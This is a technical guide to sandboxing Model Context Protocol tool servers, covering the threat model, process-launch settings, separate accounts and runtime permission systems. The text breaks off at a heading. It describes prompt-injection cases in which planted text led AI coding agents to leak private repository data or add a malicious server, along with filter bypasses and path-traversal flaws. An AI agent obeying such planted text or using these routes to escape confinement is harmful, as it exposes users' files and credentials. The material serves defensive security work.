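# Isolating Model Context Protocol servers: process launching, language runtimes, namespaces, cgroups, containers and virtual machines

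## How tool servers run and what a compromised one can reach

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools and data, such as files, databases, code repositories and web services. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. A program that offers tools through the protocol is called an MCP server, or tool server. Many of these servers run on the user's own computer, where the AI application starts them like any other program, so they can normally do whatever the user can do. Isolation uses the operating system, or a virtual machine around the server, to block access to files, connections and resources that the server does not need for its job. The mechanisms range from a few launch options to Linux kernel features, containers and complete virtual machines.

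### Clients, servers and tool calls

*MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), describes three roles. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The host runs one or more clients inside it, each connected to a single server. The server offers tools, which are functions with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the arguments they accept.

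The client first obtains the server's list of tools, and the application places their descriptions before the language model. When the user makes a request, the model decides whether a tool would help, picks one and writes the arguments. The client sends the call to the server, the server does the work, and the result goes back to the model as more text to read. On the wire a tool call is a short message in JSON-RPC, a common text format with which one program requests a function from another. Without its metadata, a call for the contents of a file looks like this:

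```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "README.md"}}}
```

Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of the official software kits for building clients and servers in July 2026. The revision it released that month made every request self-contained, with no opening handshake and no session.

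Model Context Protocol (2026) defines two standard ways to carry messages, including the stdio transport for servers on the same machine. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server as a child process, writes requests to its standard input, one per line, and reads replies from its standard output. Standard error carries log messages. To stop the server, the client closes the input, waits, and kills the process if it does not exit. If the server dies unexpectedly, the client should restart it, which improves reliability but also means that a compromised server that crashes comes back with the same permissions. The message format works over any reliable two-way stream of bytes, so a server can run inside a container or a virtual machine without any change to the protocol, as long as something relays the stream.

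The other transport is Streamable HTTP, in which the client sends each message as a web request to a single address. The server usually runs on someone else's computer. It has no process on the user's machine, so it can't directly reach the user's files, but it does hold whatever data and credentials the client sends it. Its typical failures occur away from the user's machine. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists a May 2025 flaw in the separation between customers of the work-management company Asana, which affected up to 1,000 enterprises.

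### Why a local server has the user's permissions

A process is a running program together with the memory it uses. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware, files, memory and processes, and keeps each process's memory separate. A process must ask the kernel to open a file, contact another computer or start a second program. This request is called a system call, and the kernel either does the work or returns an error. On Linux, opening a file typically goes through `openat`, making an outgoing connection through `connect`, and loading a new program through `execve`. Nearly everything a program does outside its own memory requires a system call, which is why many confinement mechanisms work at this point.

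The kernel decides whether to allow a call mainly by checking which user account the process runs under. Each process has an account number, and each file has its owner's account number and a set of permissions for the owner, a group and everyone else. A private SSH key, the file a developer uses to prove their identity to other machines, is normally readable only by its owner. This stops other people with accounts on the same computer from reading it, but not the owner's other programs, because a child process inherits the account of the process that started it. The client runs under the user's account, so the server does too. When the server requests the key, the kernel finds that the server's account number matches the owner's and opens the file.

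A process's ambient permissions are everything it may do simply because of the account it runs under. On an ordinary Linux desktop, these include reading and changing almost anything in the home directory, running any installed program and connecting to any host the machine can reach. A server that only converts currencies therefore has the same ambient permissions as one that manages the user's documents.

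A launch configuration does little to limit what a local server can reach. The sample in the official Model Context Protocol tutorial for local servers starts a file server and passes it two folders, Desktop and Downloads, as command-line arguments. The tutorial warns that the server runs with the user's account permissions and can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. Only the server's own code checks requested paths against the two folders, and a compromised server can skip that check.

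In the same tutorial, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each file operation before it runs. These prompts cover tool calls because those pass through the client. A server process can make system calls at any time without a tool call, and these don't trigger a prompt.

The Coalition for Secure AI says local stdio servers have "process-level isolation", which is true only in the sense that the client and server have separate memory and a crash in one need not bring down the other. This isolation does not limit the server's access to files or network connections. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the project's stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious local server has arbitrary code execution because the user ran it.

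### How many applications contain sensitive calls

Phone operating systems isolate apps from one another and check permissions while an app runs. MCP servers, by contrast, typically run directly on the machine with few or no boundaries, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*. To find out how much MCP applications rely on this lack of restriction, they collected the source code of 2,562 of them from MCP Market, an online directory, and searched it automatically for functions that access four kinds of resource.

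| Resource | Examples of what the code does | Applications | Share of 2,562 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | opens connections, looks up host names | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | starts other programs, runs shell commands | 1,237 | 48% |
| File | opens, reads and writes files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | allocates raw memory, loads native libraries | 25 | 1% |

These are counts of applications in one directory in 2025 whose code contains such calls. The calls are not necessarily misuse, since a weather server has to connect to a weather service and a git server has to run git. The scan skipped third-party libraries, so the counts leave out whatever those libraries do internally.

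Among the applications Li and colleagues studied, 91% of those with between 1,001 and 10,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub contain system calls (43 of 47), compared with 45% of those with ten or fewer stars (834 of 1,837). Popularity is therefore a poor reason to leave a server unconfined. Li and colleagues conclude that less popular applications are the more aggressive ones, because those with ten or fewer stars account for most of the findings, but that group is also the largest. Judging by the counts, a blanket ban on network access or on starting programs would probably break a large part of the ecosystem, so the limits have to fit the individual server.

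### Three routes to compromise

A compromised server carries out an attacker's instructions. The most direct way for an attacker to compromise one is to put malicious code into the package that the user installs, or into a later update. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists this among the attacks on local servers, along with hiding a harmful command in the launch configuration that the user copies. The Coalition for Secure AI adds packages whose names imitate those of legitimate ones. Corgea's *MCP Security Best Practices* includes a poisoned package for the email service Postmark among the incidents of 2025. Updates deserve as much suspicion as first installations. The tutorial's sample configuration downloads the server by name, confirms the installation automatically and gives no version number, so it doesn't control which release will run.

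A server that isn't malicious can also contain a flaw that an attacker exploits. Li and colleagues examined blog-publisher, a server that manages a blog by running git on the user's machine. It did not sanitize its input before building git commands, so an attacker could insert their own commands and reach entire repositories, including source code, configuration and credentials. The usual fix is to validate the input and pass it to git as separate arguments, never as text for a command shell.

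A flaw in the client can let even a remote server run commands on the user's computer. Shen and colleagues describe one such flaw in the client package mcp-remote, catalogued as CVE-2025-6514, which exposed hundreds of thousands of developer environments. A malicious server could exploit it by supplying a crafted web address during login. To prevent this, current MCP guidance requires clients to reject login addresses with dangerous schemes and never to open any address through a shell.

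The remaining route, prompt injection, leaves the server's code untouched. Language models cannot reliably distinguish data from instructions, so an attacker can plant text where an agent will read it and steer the arguments of the agent's next tool call. Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. A developer's assistant read one of these files through a repository tool, and the text led it to call a second tool and leak data from private repositories. The Coalition for Secure AI reports a similar demonstration with Supabase, a database service, in which text in a support ticket could lead an AI coding tool to expose private tables through a server with direct access to the database.

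An attacker who supplies the server's code, or who exploits a flaw that lets them run commands, can make any system call that the account permits. An attacker who controls only the arguments is limited to what the tools offer, unless the server also fails to check its input. This second kind of attack is harder to confine because the resulting calls look like legitimate work to the operating system. In the GitHub case, Shen and colleagues note that the attack bypassed traditional sandboxing because the agent used a real tool with a valid token.

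### The repository server and the six attempts

Consider a repository server on a developer's Linux laptop. It gives an AI agent tools to read files in a project, search its history, commit changes and push them to a code-hosting service. The client starts it over stdio, from a configuration like this one:

```
"repository": {
  "command": "repo-server",
  "args": ["/home/ana/shop"],
  "env": {"REPO_TOKEN": "..."}
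}
```

The server needs to read and write one project folder, `/home/ana/shop`, and to reach one remote host, called `git.example.com` here. It also needs one access token, a secret string that authorizes it at the code-hosting service. The token arrives in an environment variable, a named value that a process receives when it starts. This is normal because MCP's authorization rules do not apply to stdio servers, according to the software company Zuplo's glossary of the protocol. The server must also load its own code and libraries, and it runs git as a child process.

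Its ambient permissions extend much further, to the developer's keys, browser profile, other projects and shell settings, and to every host on the local network and the internet. An attacker who has taken over the server would try six things, and a confinement mechanism can be judged by which of them it stops.

1. Read a private key elsewhere in the home directory, such as an SSH key in `/home/ana/.ssh`. Without confinement this works, for the reason already given: the account numbers match.

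2. Write a file that another program will later run. A shell's startup file is one example. The next terminal window executes it with the developer's full permissions, whatever limits the server itself was under. Some files of this kind lie inside the project folder, build scripts and git's own hook scripts among them, so restricting the server to its folder closes only part of this path.

3. Send its token to an unapproved host. The server holds the token by design, and an ordinary account may connect anywhere. Blocking other hosts still leaves the possibility of a leak through the approved one.

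4. Exhaust memory, processor time or process slots, meaning the limited number of processes that can exist at once. The developer's other programs draw on the same supply, and a greedy server can freeze the machine. The MCP project does not treat it as a security vulnerability in its software kits if one end of a stdio connection merely crashes, hangs or starves the other, so protection has to come from outside the protocol.

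5. Attack the kernel or the isolation software. An unconfined server does not need this for the attempts above, but a kernel flaw could raise it from one user's permissions to control of the whole machine. For a confined server, a successful attack of this kind is an escape: code acts outside the boundary that was supposed to hold it.

6. Return a false or manipulative tool result. The server could report that a file contains no changes when it does, or add text that steers the agent into calling a different server's tool. A false result can be a perfectly valid message, and sending it breaks no rule that the kernel enforces.

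An attacker can reach all six through malicious code in the package or a flaw that lets them run commands. An attacker who can only steer a tool's arguments is limited to what the tools allow. A tool that writes files can plant a script in the project folder, and a tool that pushes commits can send private code to a public repository on the approved host. Reading the SSH key would require a tool that accepts paths outside the project.

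A compromised remote server can misuse the token it holds and falsify its results, but it cannot reach the laptop's files unless the client has a flaw like the one in mcp-remote. Moving a server to another machine therefore does not prevent false results. Li and colleagues discuss, among other cases, a web-research server that could feed biased content or phishing links into an agent's findings, which file permissions would not prevent.

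### What the MCP guidance requires

Like other internet standards, MCP's documents use MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations. For local servers, MCP's official *Security Best Practices* page requires consent and recommends sandboxing.

The consent rule applies to clients that offer one-click setup of a local server. Before running anything, such a client must show the exact command, untruncated and with all its arguments, identify it as potentially dangerous code execution, obtain the user's explicit approval and allow cancellation. The rule grew out of Delimarsky's (2025) proposal, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, which notes that clients could otherwise run commands embedded in a configuration without the user seeing them. Auth0's *MCP November 2025 Specification Update* dates its addition to the guidance to the November 2025 revision of the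 protocol.

The recommendations come closer to isolation. Clients should run server commands in a sandbox with minimal default privileges, restrict access to the file system, network and other resources, and let users grant more privileges where a server needs them. Clients should also warn users that a server runs with the same privileges as the client. A client that does none of this but shows a proper consent dialog still meets the mandatory requirements.

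User consent is a weak substitute for isolation because the dialog displays only a command, which for most servers is little more than a package name. The dialog can expose a harmful startup command, but it cannot show what the package contains or what later updates will contain. Consent also doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw or steering arguments to misuse a server that the user was right to approve. The one-click rule doesn't cover users who edit the configuration file by hand, as in the official tutorial. Delimarsky concedes part of this and lists the remaining risks: users may approve malicious commands despite the warning, attackers may craft commands that look legitimate, and clients may implement the dialog badly.

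The protocol's Roots feature let a client tell a server which directories to work in. The July 2026 revision deprecated it, and Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests passing directories as tool parameters or in the server's configuration instead. Losing Roots removes little protection, because it relied on the server's cooperation, as its replacements do. Under the project's security policy, whoever runs a stdio server at reduced privilege is responsible for enforcing the isolation.

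## Starting a server as a separate process

The client starts a stdio server, so it can restrict the server before any of the server's code runs. It uses a process-launching library for this: `ProcessBuilder` in Java, `subprocess` in Python, or `spawn` in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. On Linux all three come down to roughly the same steps:

1. The client creates pipes, one-way channels that carry bytes through a small buffer in the kernel.
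2. The kernel creates a child process.
3. Inside the child, the library's own code connects the pipes to standard input, output and error, switches to the working directory and closes other open files.
4. The child calls `execve`, which replaces the library's code with the server program and passes it the arguments and environment variables.

The process keeps its user account, working directory and resource limits through `execve`, so the server inherits whatever the launcher leaves unchanged. Java's documentation, *Class ProcessBuilder*, lists the command, the environment, the working directory and the three streams as the settings a program can choose. Python and Node offer a few more settings.

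| Setting | Java `ProcessBuilder` | Python `subprocess.Popen` | Node `spawn` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, if unset | copy of the client's | copy of the client's | copy of the client's |
| Working directory, if unset | the client's | the client's | the client's |
| Shell | only if named as the command | off unless `shell=True` | off unless `shell: true` |
| New process group | no option | `start_new_session` | `detached` |
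| Different user account | no option | `user`, `group` | `uid`, `gid` |
| Resource limits | no option | `preexec_fn`, unsafe in clients with several threads | no option |

If a library has no option for a setting, the client can start a small helper program that applies the setting and then runs the server. Linux includes `prlimit` for resource limits and `setsid` for a new process group.

### What the separation provides

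If a client loaded its tools as a library, a compromised tool could read the client's memory, including the conversation and other servers' tokens. Running the server as a separate process prevents this, keeps a server crash from bringing down the client, and lets the client kill the server by its process ID. The memory boundary is weaker between processes running under the same account, because Linux has a debugging interface through which one can read the other's memory. Some distributions, including Ubuntu, restrict this interface by default to a process's own descendants, which protects the client from its servers.

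Setting a working directory doesn't restrict which files the server can reach. It only sets the starting point for relative paths. If the repository server's working directory is `/home/ana/shop`, opening `README.md` opens `/home/ana/shop/README.md`. If the server uses a full path, such as the path to a key in `/home/ana/.ssh`, the kernel ignores the working directory. A path that begins with `..` leads outside the working directory, and the server can also switch to another directory at any time.

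### Commands as lists

A launcher can pass the command as a list, with one element per argument, or as a single string for a shell to interpret. In a shell string, characters such as `;` and `$` have special meaning, so a file name that contains them can start a second command. With a list, the kernel delivers each element to the program unchanged. (On Windows a program receives one string and splits it up itself, so the guarantee is weaker there.)

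Passing arguments as a list doesn't stop the program from reading an outsider's argument as an option if it begins with a hyphen, and some programs have options that run other programs. It also gives no protection if the outsider can choose the command itself.

### The April 2026 disclosures

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (April 2026) concerns applications that let outsiders choose the command that starts a server. The security firm Cantina shows from the code of the official MCP software development kits (SDKs) for Python and TypeScript that they pass the configured command and arguments directly to process creation. If an application copies a user's input into those fields, the user decides what runs on the application's machine. OX Security notes that the command runs even if it isn't an MCP server, because the client can discover the mistake only after starting the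 program.

In most of the cases, the application failed to separate people who may send it data from people who may run programs on it. LangFlow, an IBM-owned framework for building AI applications, let visitors configure a stdio server without logging in, which exposed the whole machine. OX Security found 915 LangFlow instances on the public internet. Letta AI's web interface offered only remote transports, but its backend also accepted stdio settings, so any logged-in user could run commands on the production servers. In the code editor Windsurf, the AI agent could edit the MCP configuration file. Text from a malicious website could lead the agent to add a server, which then started without further action by the user.

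Flowise, a similar application builder, had tried to prevent this by allowing only certain commands and stripping special characters. OX Security bypassed the filter by using an allowed program that could start other programs.

OX Security ran commands on six live services, and nine of eleven MCP directories accepted its proof-of-concept malicious server. It listed ten affected products, marking three as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), six as reported and one as carrying a warning. Its headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are less informative. The download figure counts every program that contains the launch function, whether or not an outsider can reach that function. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that draws on the full report, reports that OX Security confirmed 7,374 public servers as vulnerable.

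OX Security asked Anthropic to change the SDKs, and Anthropic declined. In the reply that flyingpenguin reproduces, Anthropic describes the behavior as an explicit part of how stdio servers work and says "this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes only the word "expected" to Anthropic on the record, and the rest to OX Security. Anthropic did update its security document to advise caution when using stdio adapters. LangChain, whose adapter passes settings through in the same way, likewise made application developers responsible for checking untrusted input.

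Anthropic is right that a function for launching programs has to launch the program it receives, and `ProcessBuilder` does the same. But the interface could have been made safer with little extra work. OX Security proposed that developers either define the allowed commands in advance and let users choose only from those, or set a flag to acknowledge the danger. The Flowise case supports the predefined list, as long as each entry fixes the complete command, including its arguments. A list of permitted program names fails if any of those programs can start another. Neither proposal would confine a server once it is running, and OX Security separately advises running MCP services in a sandbox.

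### Which environment variables the server receives

Developers often keep API keys in environment variables, and all three launching libraries copy the client's whole environment to the server by default. Only some of the official SDKs correct this.

The Python SDK passes the server a short default list of environment variables plus any that the server's configuration adds, according to its Model Context Protocol documentation. The TypeScript equivalent, Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*, also starts from a restricted default. On Linux and macOS the list is `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER`. According to a comment in the TypeScript code, reproduced in Glama's *Codebase MCP*, the list follows `sudo`, the standard tool for running a command under another account. Both SDKs also drop values that begin with `()`, the form in which bash once passed functions between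 processes. A 2014 bash flaw, Shellshock, let attackers run commands through such values.

The C# SDK passes all of the client's environment variables to the server by default. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* warns that these include credentials such as `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` and `GITHUB_TOKEN` unless the developer sets `InheritEnvironmentVariables` to false, and it supplies a curated list of variables to use instead. The Go SDK starts the server through Go's standard `exec.Cmd`, according to Model Context Protocol's *Support for the MCP base protocol*. `exec.Cmd` also copies the full environment unless the program sets one. A Java client has to call `clear()` on the environment map before adding variables, because adding them doesn't remove the inherited ones.

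Servers can break when they are launched with only some of the user's environment variables. fbricon (2025), a contributor to the coding assistant Continue, found that Continue couldn't locate the program that launches Node-based servers, because a version manager on that machine relied on variables that Continue did not pass. The proposed fix passed the entire environment, although fbricon noted that adding `HOME` and perhaps a couple of other variables might be enough. Adding the missing variables by name is safer, because passing the full environment exposes every key the developer has loaded.

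Even a clean environment mainly prevents accidental leaks. On Linux, a process can read the starting environment of other processes under the same account through `/proc`, so a compromised server can look up the variables the client withheld. Blocking this requires running the server under a different account or using a kernel isolation mechanism.

### Open files and full pipes

A process refers to each open file or connection by a number, its file descriptor. The kernel checks file permissions when a process opens a file, not at each later read, so a server that inherits a descriptor may have access to a file it could not open itself. By default, Java and Python close all descriptors in the child except the three standard ones, and Node marks its own to close at `execve`. Keeping these defaults reduces the risk of giving a server unintended access.

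An MCP client may ignore the logs a server writes to standard error, but it still has to read and discard them or direct them elsewhere. A pipe on Linux normally holds 64 KiB. If the repository server writes detailed logs to standard error and the client reads only standard output, the logs can fill the pipe, and the server's next write to it blocks until something reads from it. The server then never sends its reply, and the client waits indefinitely. Java's option to merge standard error into standard output would cause a new problem, since standard output may carry only MCP messages.

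The same thing can happen during shutdown. A server that is stuck writing its output can't read its input, so the Python SDK keeps emptying the output pipe while it closes the connection. The client also needs to limit message size, because a compromised server could send an endless line and fill the client's memory. By default, the TypeScript SDK closes the connection when a single message exceeds 10 MB. The Python SDK's read loop keeps adding to its buffer until a newline arrives, with no size check.

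### Stopping the server and its children

The Model Context Protocol recommends that a server exit when its input closes, but a compromised server can ignore this, along with any request to cancel a call. The client therefore needs a deadline, such as the five seconds that the C# SDK waits by default at shutdown. If the deadline passes, a client on Linux typically sends `SIGTERM`, which a process can handle or ignore, and then `SIGKILL`, which it can't.

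Killing only the server leaves its child processes, such as a long git operation, running. If the launcher puts the server in a new process group, it can signal every process in the group at once. The Python SDK kills the whole process tree, and on Windows a Job Object can serve the same purpose. On Linux, a malicious child process can survive by leaving its process group, but the launcher can still kill it if the server runs in a cgroup.

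If the client crashes before it can clean up, the server may keep running. In *Stdio transport*, arcivanov reported that a server built with the Python SDK kept running indefinitely after its client died, even though its input had closed.

### Per-process limits

Linux gives each process a set of resource limits, or rlimits, which can cap its address space, processor time, open files and the size of any file it writes. An ordinary process can lower its hard limits but not raise them again, so a server can't undo the hard limits its launcher set. The server's child processes inherit its limits.

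Each child process gets its own allowance, though, so a server limited to 2 GiB of address space can start ten children with 2 GiB each. For the limit on the number of processes, the kernel counts every process and thread running under the account. If Ana already has 300 running, a limit of 64 would prevent her server from starting git. Java and Node reserve far more address space than they use, so they may not start under a tight limit. A processor-time limit applies to the total used since launch, so it eventually kills a long-running server even if it is working properly.

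### A separate user account

A server running under its own account, say `mcp-repo`, fails the kernel's ownership check and cannot open Ana's private key. The same check protects her shell's startup file and the client's environment. Each server needs its own account, because servers that share one can read each other's files.

An ordinary process can't switch to another account, so the client needs a privileged helper, such as a `sudo` rule that permits one exact command. The helper also has to enforce the deadline, because the client can't kill a process that belongs to another account. Both accounts need access to the project folder, usually through a shared group, and `mcp-repo` needs permission to pass through Ana's home directory to reach it. Git won't work in a repository that another account owns until the server's git settings list that repository as safe.

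### The repository server, launched two ways

A plain launch in Python passes the configured command along with everything in the client's environment:

```
Popen(["repo-server", "/home/ana/shop"],
      stdin=PIPE, stdout=PIPE,
      env={**os.environ, "REPO_TOKEN": token})
```

In a careful launch, a privileged helper runs the following code and relays the messages:

```
Popen(["/usr/bin/prlimit", "--as=2147483648", "--nproc=64",
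       "/opt/repo/bin/repo-server", "/home/ana/shop"],
      stdin=PIPE, stdout=PIPE, stderr=log_file,
      cwd="/home/ana/shop",
      env={"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin", "HOME": "/var/lib/mcp-repo",
           "REPO_TOKEN": token},
      user="mcp-repo", group="mcp-repo", extra_groups=["shop"],
      start_new_session=True)
```

Giving the full path to the server prevents another program of the same name from running in its place. The middle column below shows the result of the careful settings without the separate account. It also leaves out the process limit, which would count Ana's own programs if the server ran under her account.

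| Attempt | Plain launch | Careful, same account | Careful, separate account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a private key | succeeds | succeeds | stopped |
| 2. Write a file that another program runs | succeeds | succeeds | stopped in Ana's home, open in the project folder |
| 3. Send the token to an unapproved host | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| 4. Exhaust memory, processor time or process slots | succeeds | slowed | process slots protected, memory and processor time not |
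| 5. Attack the kernel | possible | possible | possible |
| 6. Return a false result | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The separate account provides nearly all of the protection. The other settings prevent accidents, such as leaked keys, stalled pipes and leftover processes, but they barely hinder an attacker who controls the server's code. Even the careful launch allows 64 processes with 2 GiB of address space each, or 128 GiB in total, which is more memory than most laptops have.

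## Limits set by the server's own code and its language runtime

Giving each server its own account requires a privileged helper and some setup, and few users will do that for everything they install. They are more likely to encounter limits inside the server itself. A file server checks each requested path against a list of folders, and a database server rejects statements that would change data. A language runtime, the software that executes programs in a language such as JavaScript or Java, can apply similar checks to the programs it runs. All these checks run in the server's own process, before a request reaches the kernel.

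### Why a text comparison admits the wrong folder

The Filesystem server, a reference implementation from the MCP project, gives an agent tools to list, read and write files in the folders named at launch. Until July 2025 it tested whether a path lay in an allowed folder by checking whether the path's text began with the folder's text. Suppose the repository server did the same, and Ana also had a folder called `shop-private`:

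```
allowed = "/home/ana/shop"
path    = "/home/ana/shop-private/keys.txt"

path.startswith(allowed)             # True: the first 14 characters match
Path(path).is_relative_to(allowed)   # False: "shop-private" is not "shop"
```

A path is a sequence of names separated by slashes. The first test ignores the separators, so it accepts any sibling folder whose name begins with the allowed folder's name. The second compares whole names, called components, so it rejects those siblings.

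Beber's *EscapeRoute* showed that this flaw, CVE-2025-53110, let an agent's ordinary tool calls list, read and write files in such sibling folders. The attacker didn't need to run any code in the server. Beber reported the flaw on March 30, 2025, and the fix came out on July 1, in version 2025.7.1 according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025). Miggo, a security company, reads the patch as requiring a separator after the folder's name.

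In Python, joining `/home/ana/shop` to a requested absolute path silently discards the first part, so the server opens exactly what the caller asked for. `..` components can also lead out of the folder, although two dots within a name such as `1.0..2.0` are harmless. The `path_security` module in the official Model Context Protocol Python SDK has helper functions for both cases.

### Symbolic links and the gap between check and use

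A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file-system entry that redirects to another path. A link named `notes` inside Ana's project could lead to `/home/ana/.ssh`, and comparing the text of the path `/home/ana/shop/notes` would not reveal this. An outsider may be able to put such a link there without access to her laptop, because git stores symlinks in commits and recreates them on checkout.

The server therefore has to resolve the path, following every link and `..` to the real location, before comparing it with the allowed folders. The Filesystem server did resolve links, but a second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, defeated the check. When a link's target lay outside the allowed folders, the code raised an error, which was caught by a handler meant for files that don't exist yet. The handler checked only the folder containing the link. If that folder was allowed, the operation went ahead, with access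 to any file the server's account could reach. Beber used this flaw on macOS to write a file that started a program at the next login (attempt 2). The July release fixed both flaws.

Even a correct check is only reliable at the moment it runs. If another process replaces a folder with a link after the check but before the server opens the file, the server can open a different file from the one it approved. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, calls this a time-of-check/time-of-use race. Exploiting it requires the ability to change files while the server is working, but the repository server's own tools may be enough, since one call could check out a branch while another reads a file.

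The Filesystem server's write functions had this weakness too. According to Miggo, the patched server creates a new file only if nothing exists under that name, and replaces an existing file by writing a temporary one and renaming it. Both measures protect the last component of the path but don't prevent another process from swapping a folder earlier in it.

### Resolve, compare, open

A sound check has three steps, in this order:

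1. Resolve the allowed folder and the requested path, following all links.
2. Compare the two component by component, and reject the request if the result lies outside the folder.
3. Open the file by its remaining relative path, starting from a directory that the server already holds open.

The third step closes the gap by making checking and opening a single operation. The server opens the project folder once at startup and keeps the file descriptor. On Linux, it can then pass that descriptor and a relative path to the system call `openat2`. With the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the call fails if any part of the path leads outside the folder, according to the manual page *openat2(2)*. The option also rejects links with absolute targets, even ones that point back into the folder, so some legitimate projects will produce errors. It still follows mount points, where another file system appears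 inside the folder, unless the program adds another option.

The call has existed since Linux 5.6, but the standard C library on most distributions has no function for it, and support in programming languages is uneven. Go has offered the same protection since version 1.24 through its `os.Root` type, although a comment in the Go source still lists a race in the functions that change a file's permissions, owner or timestamps. The Python SDK's helper, `safe_join`, performs only the first two steps, and the protocol's guidance recommends additional protection where files may change during a request. Node's file functions have no equivalent of `openat`, and Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* concludes that JavaScript code can't close the gap there without a native add-on. Many MCP servers, including Filesystem, run on Node.

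None of this applies to git when the repository server starts it as a child process, because git opens files itself without calling the server's path check.

### Other rules in server code

Amazon Web Services (AWS) published at least four bulletins between March and September 2026 about limits in its own MCP servers. AWS's *CVE-2026-4270* (2026) concerns a way around the file-access restrictions of its API server, and *CVE-2026-18953* (2026) concerns a tool that could write files outside its working directory.

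AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) describes one of the two flaws that did not involve paths. The API server had an optional policy for denying particular cloud operations. If the server failed to load the policy's data at startup, it kept running and skipped the check until the process ended. A safer server would exit, because users have no reason to suspect that the policy is off when the tool still works.

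The MCP database server in AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) had a read-only mode that inspected each SQL statement, but comments inside a forbidden statement could let it through. AWS calls this mode a best-effort safeguard and says the effective boundary is the permissions of the configured database account. Those permissions deserve more trust because the database enforcing them interprets the statement it is about to run, while the MCP server has to predict that interpretation from the text.

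### MCP roots

Roots are the folders that a client announces through the Model Context Protocol's Roots feature. The current specification describes them as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism", although the June 2025 version defined them as the "boundaries of where servers can operate", which reads like a restriction. The feature is now deprecated but stays in the specification for at least twelve months after the July 2026 revision.

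Roots could even widen a server's scope. According to the Filesystem server's README, reproduced in the Archestra catalogue, roots from the client replace the folders given on the command line. If Ana starts that server with `/home/ana/shop` and her client sends `/home/ana` as a root, the server accepts paths anywhere in her home directory. Only a limit outside the server can then confine it to the folder in the launch configuration.

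### Deno

A runtime can check file and network access for every program it executes, so that each server's author doesn't have to write the checks. Deno, a runtime for JavaScript and TypeScript, does this by default. A program started without permission flags can calculate, but it can't open arbitrary files, contact hosts, read environment variables or start other programs. The repository server might run like this:

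```
deno run --no-prompt --cached-only --frozen \
  --allow-read=/home/ana/shop --allow-write=/home/ana/shop \
  --allow-net=git.example.com --allow-env=REPO_TOKEN \
  --allow-run=git \
  repo-server.ts
```

When the server calls one of Deno's functions for files or connections, the runtime checks the request against the permission flags and either performs it or returns an error. In a terminal, Deno would prompt the user for a missing permission, but a stdio server writes to a pipe, so the request fails. By default, Deno can fetch modules from a few public registries without network permission. The `--cached-only` and `--frozen` flags keep the server from loading new code.

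All code on the same thread has the same permissions. If an attacker compromises one of the server's libraries, that library can read the project and use the token just as the server can. Deno's *Security and permissions* suggests moving untrusted code into a worker, a separate thread that can have fewer permissions.

Symlinks can also bypass Deno's file permissions, because Deno checks a link's own location rather than its target. A program allowed to read `/home/ana/shop` can therefore read Ana's SSH key through a link in that folder. Deno requires broader permissions for links into sensitive system folders such as `/proc`, and a program needs unrestricted read and write access to create a link. The second rule doesn't stop a link that arrived in a commit, because Ana's own git created it.

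The most important flag in the command is `--allow-run=git`. A child process runs outside Deno's checks, with all the permissions of the account. Git also executes hook scripts stored in the project folder, where the server is allowed to write, so a compromised server can add a hook that runs without any confinement. Deno advises treating permission to start programs as permission for everything when deciding whether to trust code. The same advice covers `--allow-ffi`, which loads native libraries. Their machine code can make system calls directly, bypassing Deno's checks, which are in the JavaScript layer above.

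A repository server that used a git library written in JavaScript wouldn't need `--allow-run`, so its other permission flags would actually restrict what it can do. A memory flaw in the JavaScript engine could still let an attacker run machine code in the process. For untrusted code, Deno recommends adding operating-system sandboxing or a virtual machine.

Organizations can also move permission decisions out of the server process. Deno can send every permission request to a separate program, called a permission broker, and it terminates the server if the broker disconnects or replies incorrectly. This avoids the failure in AWS's API server. However, native code can bypass the broker as easily as it bypasses the flags, because the broker relies on the runtime to send it requests.

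### Node's permission model

Node gives programs full access unless the user starts it with `--permission`. With that flag, Node restricts network access, child processes, worker threads, native add-ons, and file access through its standard file module. Other flags restore each of these. File access can be restored for specific folders, but network access is all or nothing, so a server that needs to contact `git.example.com` must be allowed to contact any host.

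Node.js' *Permissions* describes the runtime's permission model as a "seat belt" that keeps trusted code from touching resources by accident, and warns that malicious code can bypass it. It lists several gaps. Node follows symlinks out of the permitted folders, and most of the checks don't apply to operations on files that are already open. The database module, `node:sqlite`, may provide another way to reach files. A restricted process can also make another Node process under the same account open its debugging interface, even if that other process is unrestricted. The documentation recommends preventing this with a separate user account or another form of operating-system isolation.

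Node's path patterns can reproduce the sibling-folder mistake. A permission for `/home/ana/shop*` also covers `shop-private`, and Node ignores anything after the asterisk, so `/home/*.js` covers everything under `/home`. If the folder exists at startup, its path without an asterisk covers only the folder and its contents.

Node's permission model is still useful for catching mistakes in a server the user trusts, and it takes little effort to try. Its audit mode, `--permission-audit`, lets the program continue but reports what Node would have refused, which helps the user work out which flags a server needs. For servers launched through `npx`, the package runner in the official tutorial's sample configuration, Node's flags can apply to the server's process but not to `npx` itself.

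### Why Java disabled its Security Manager

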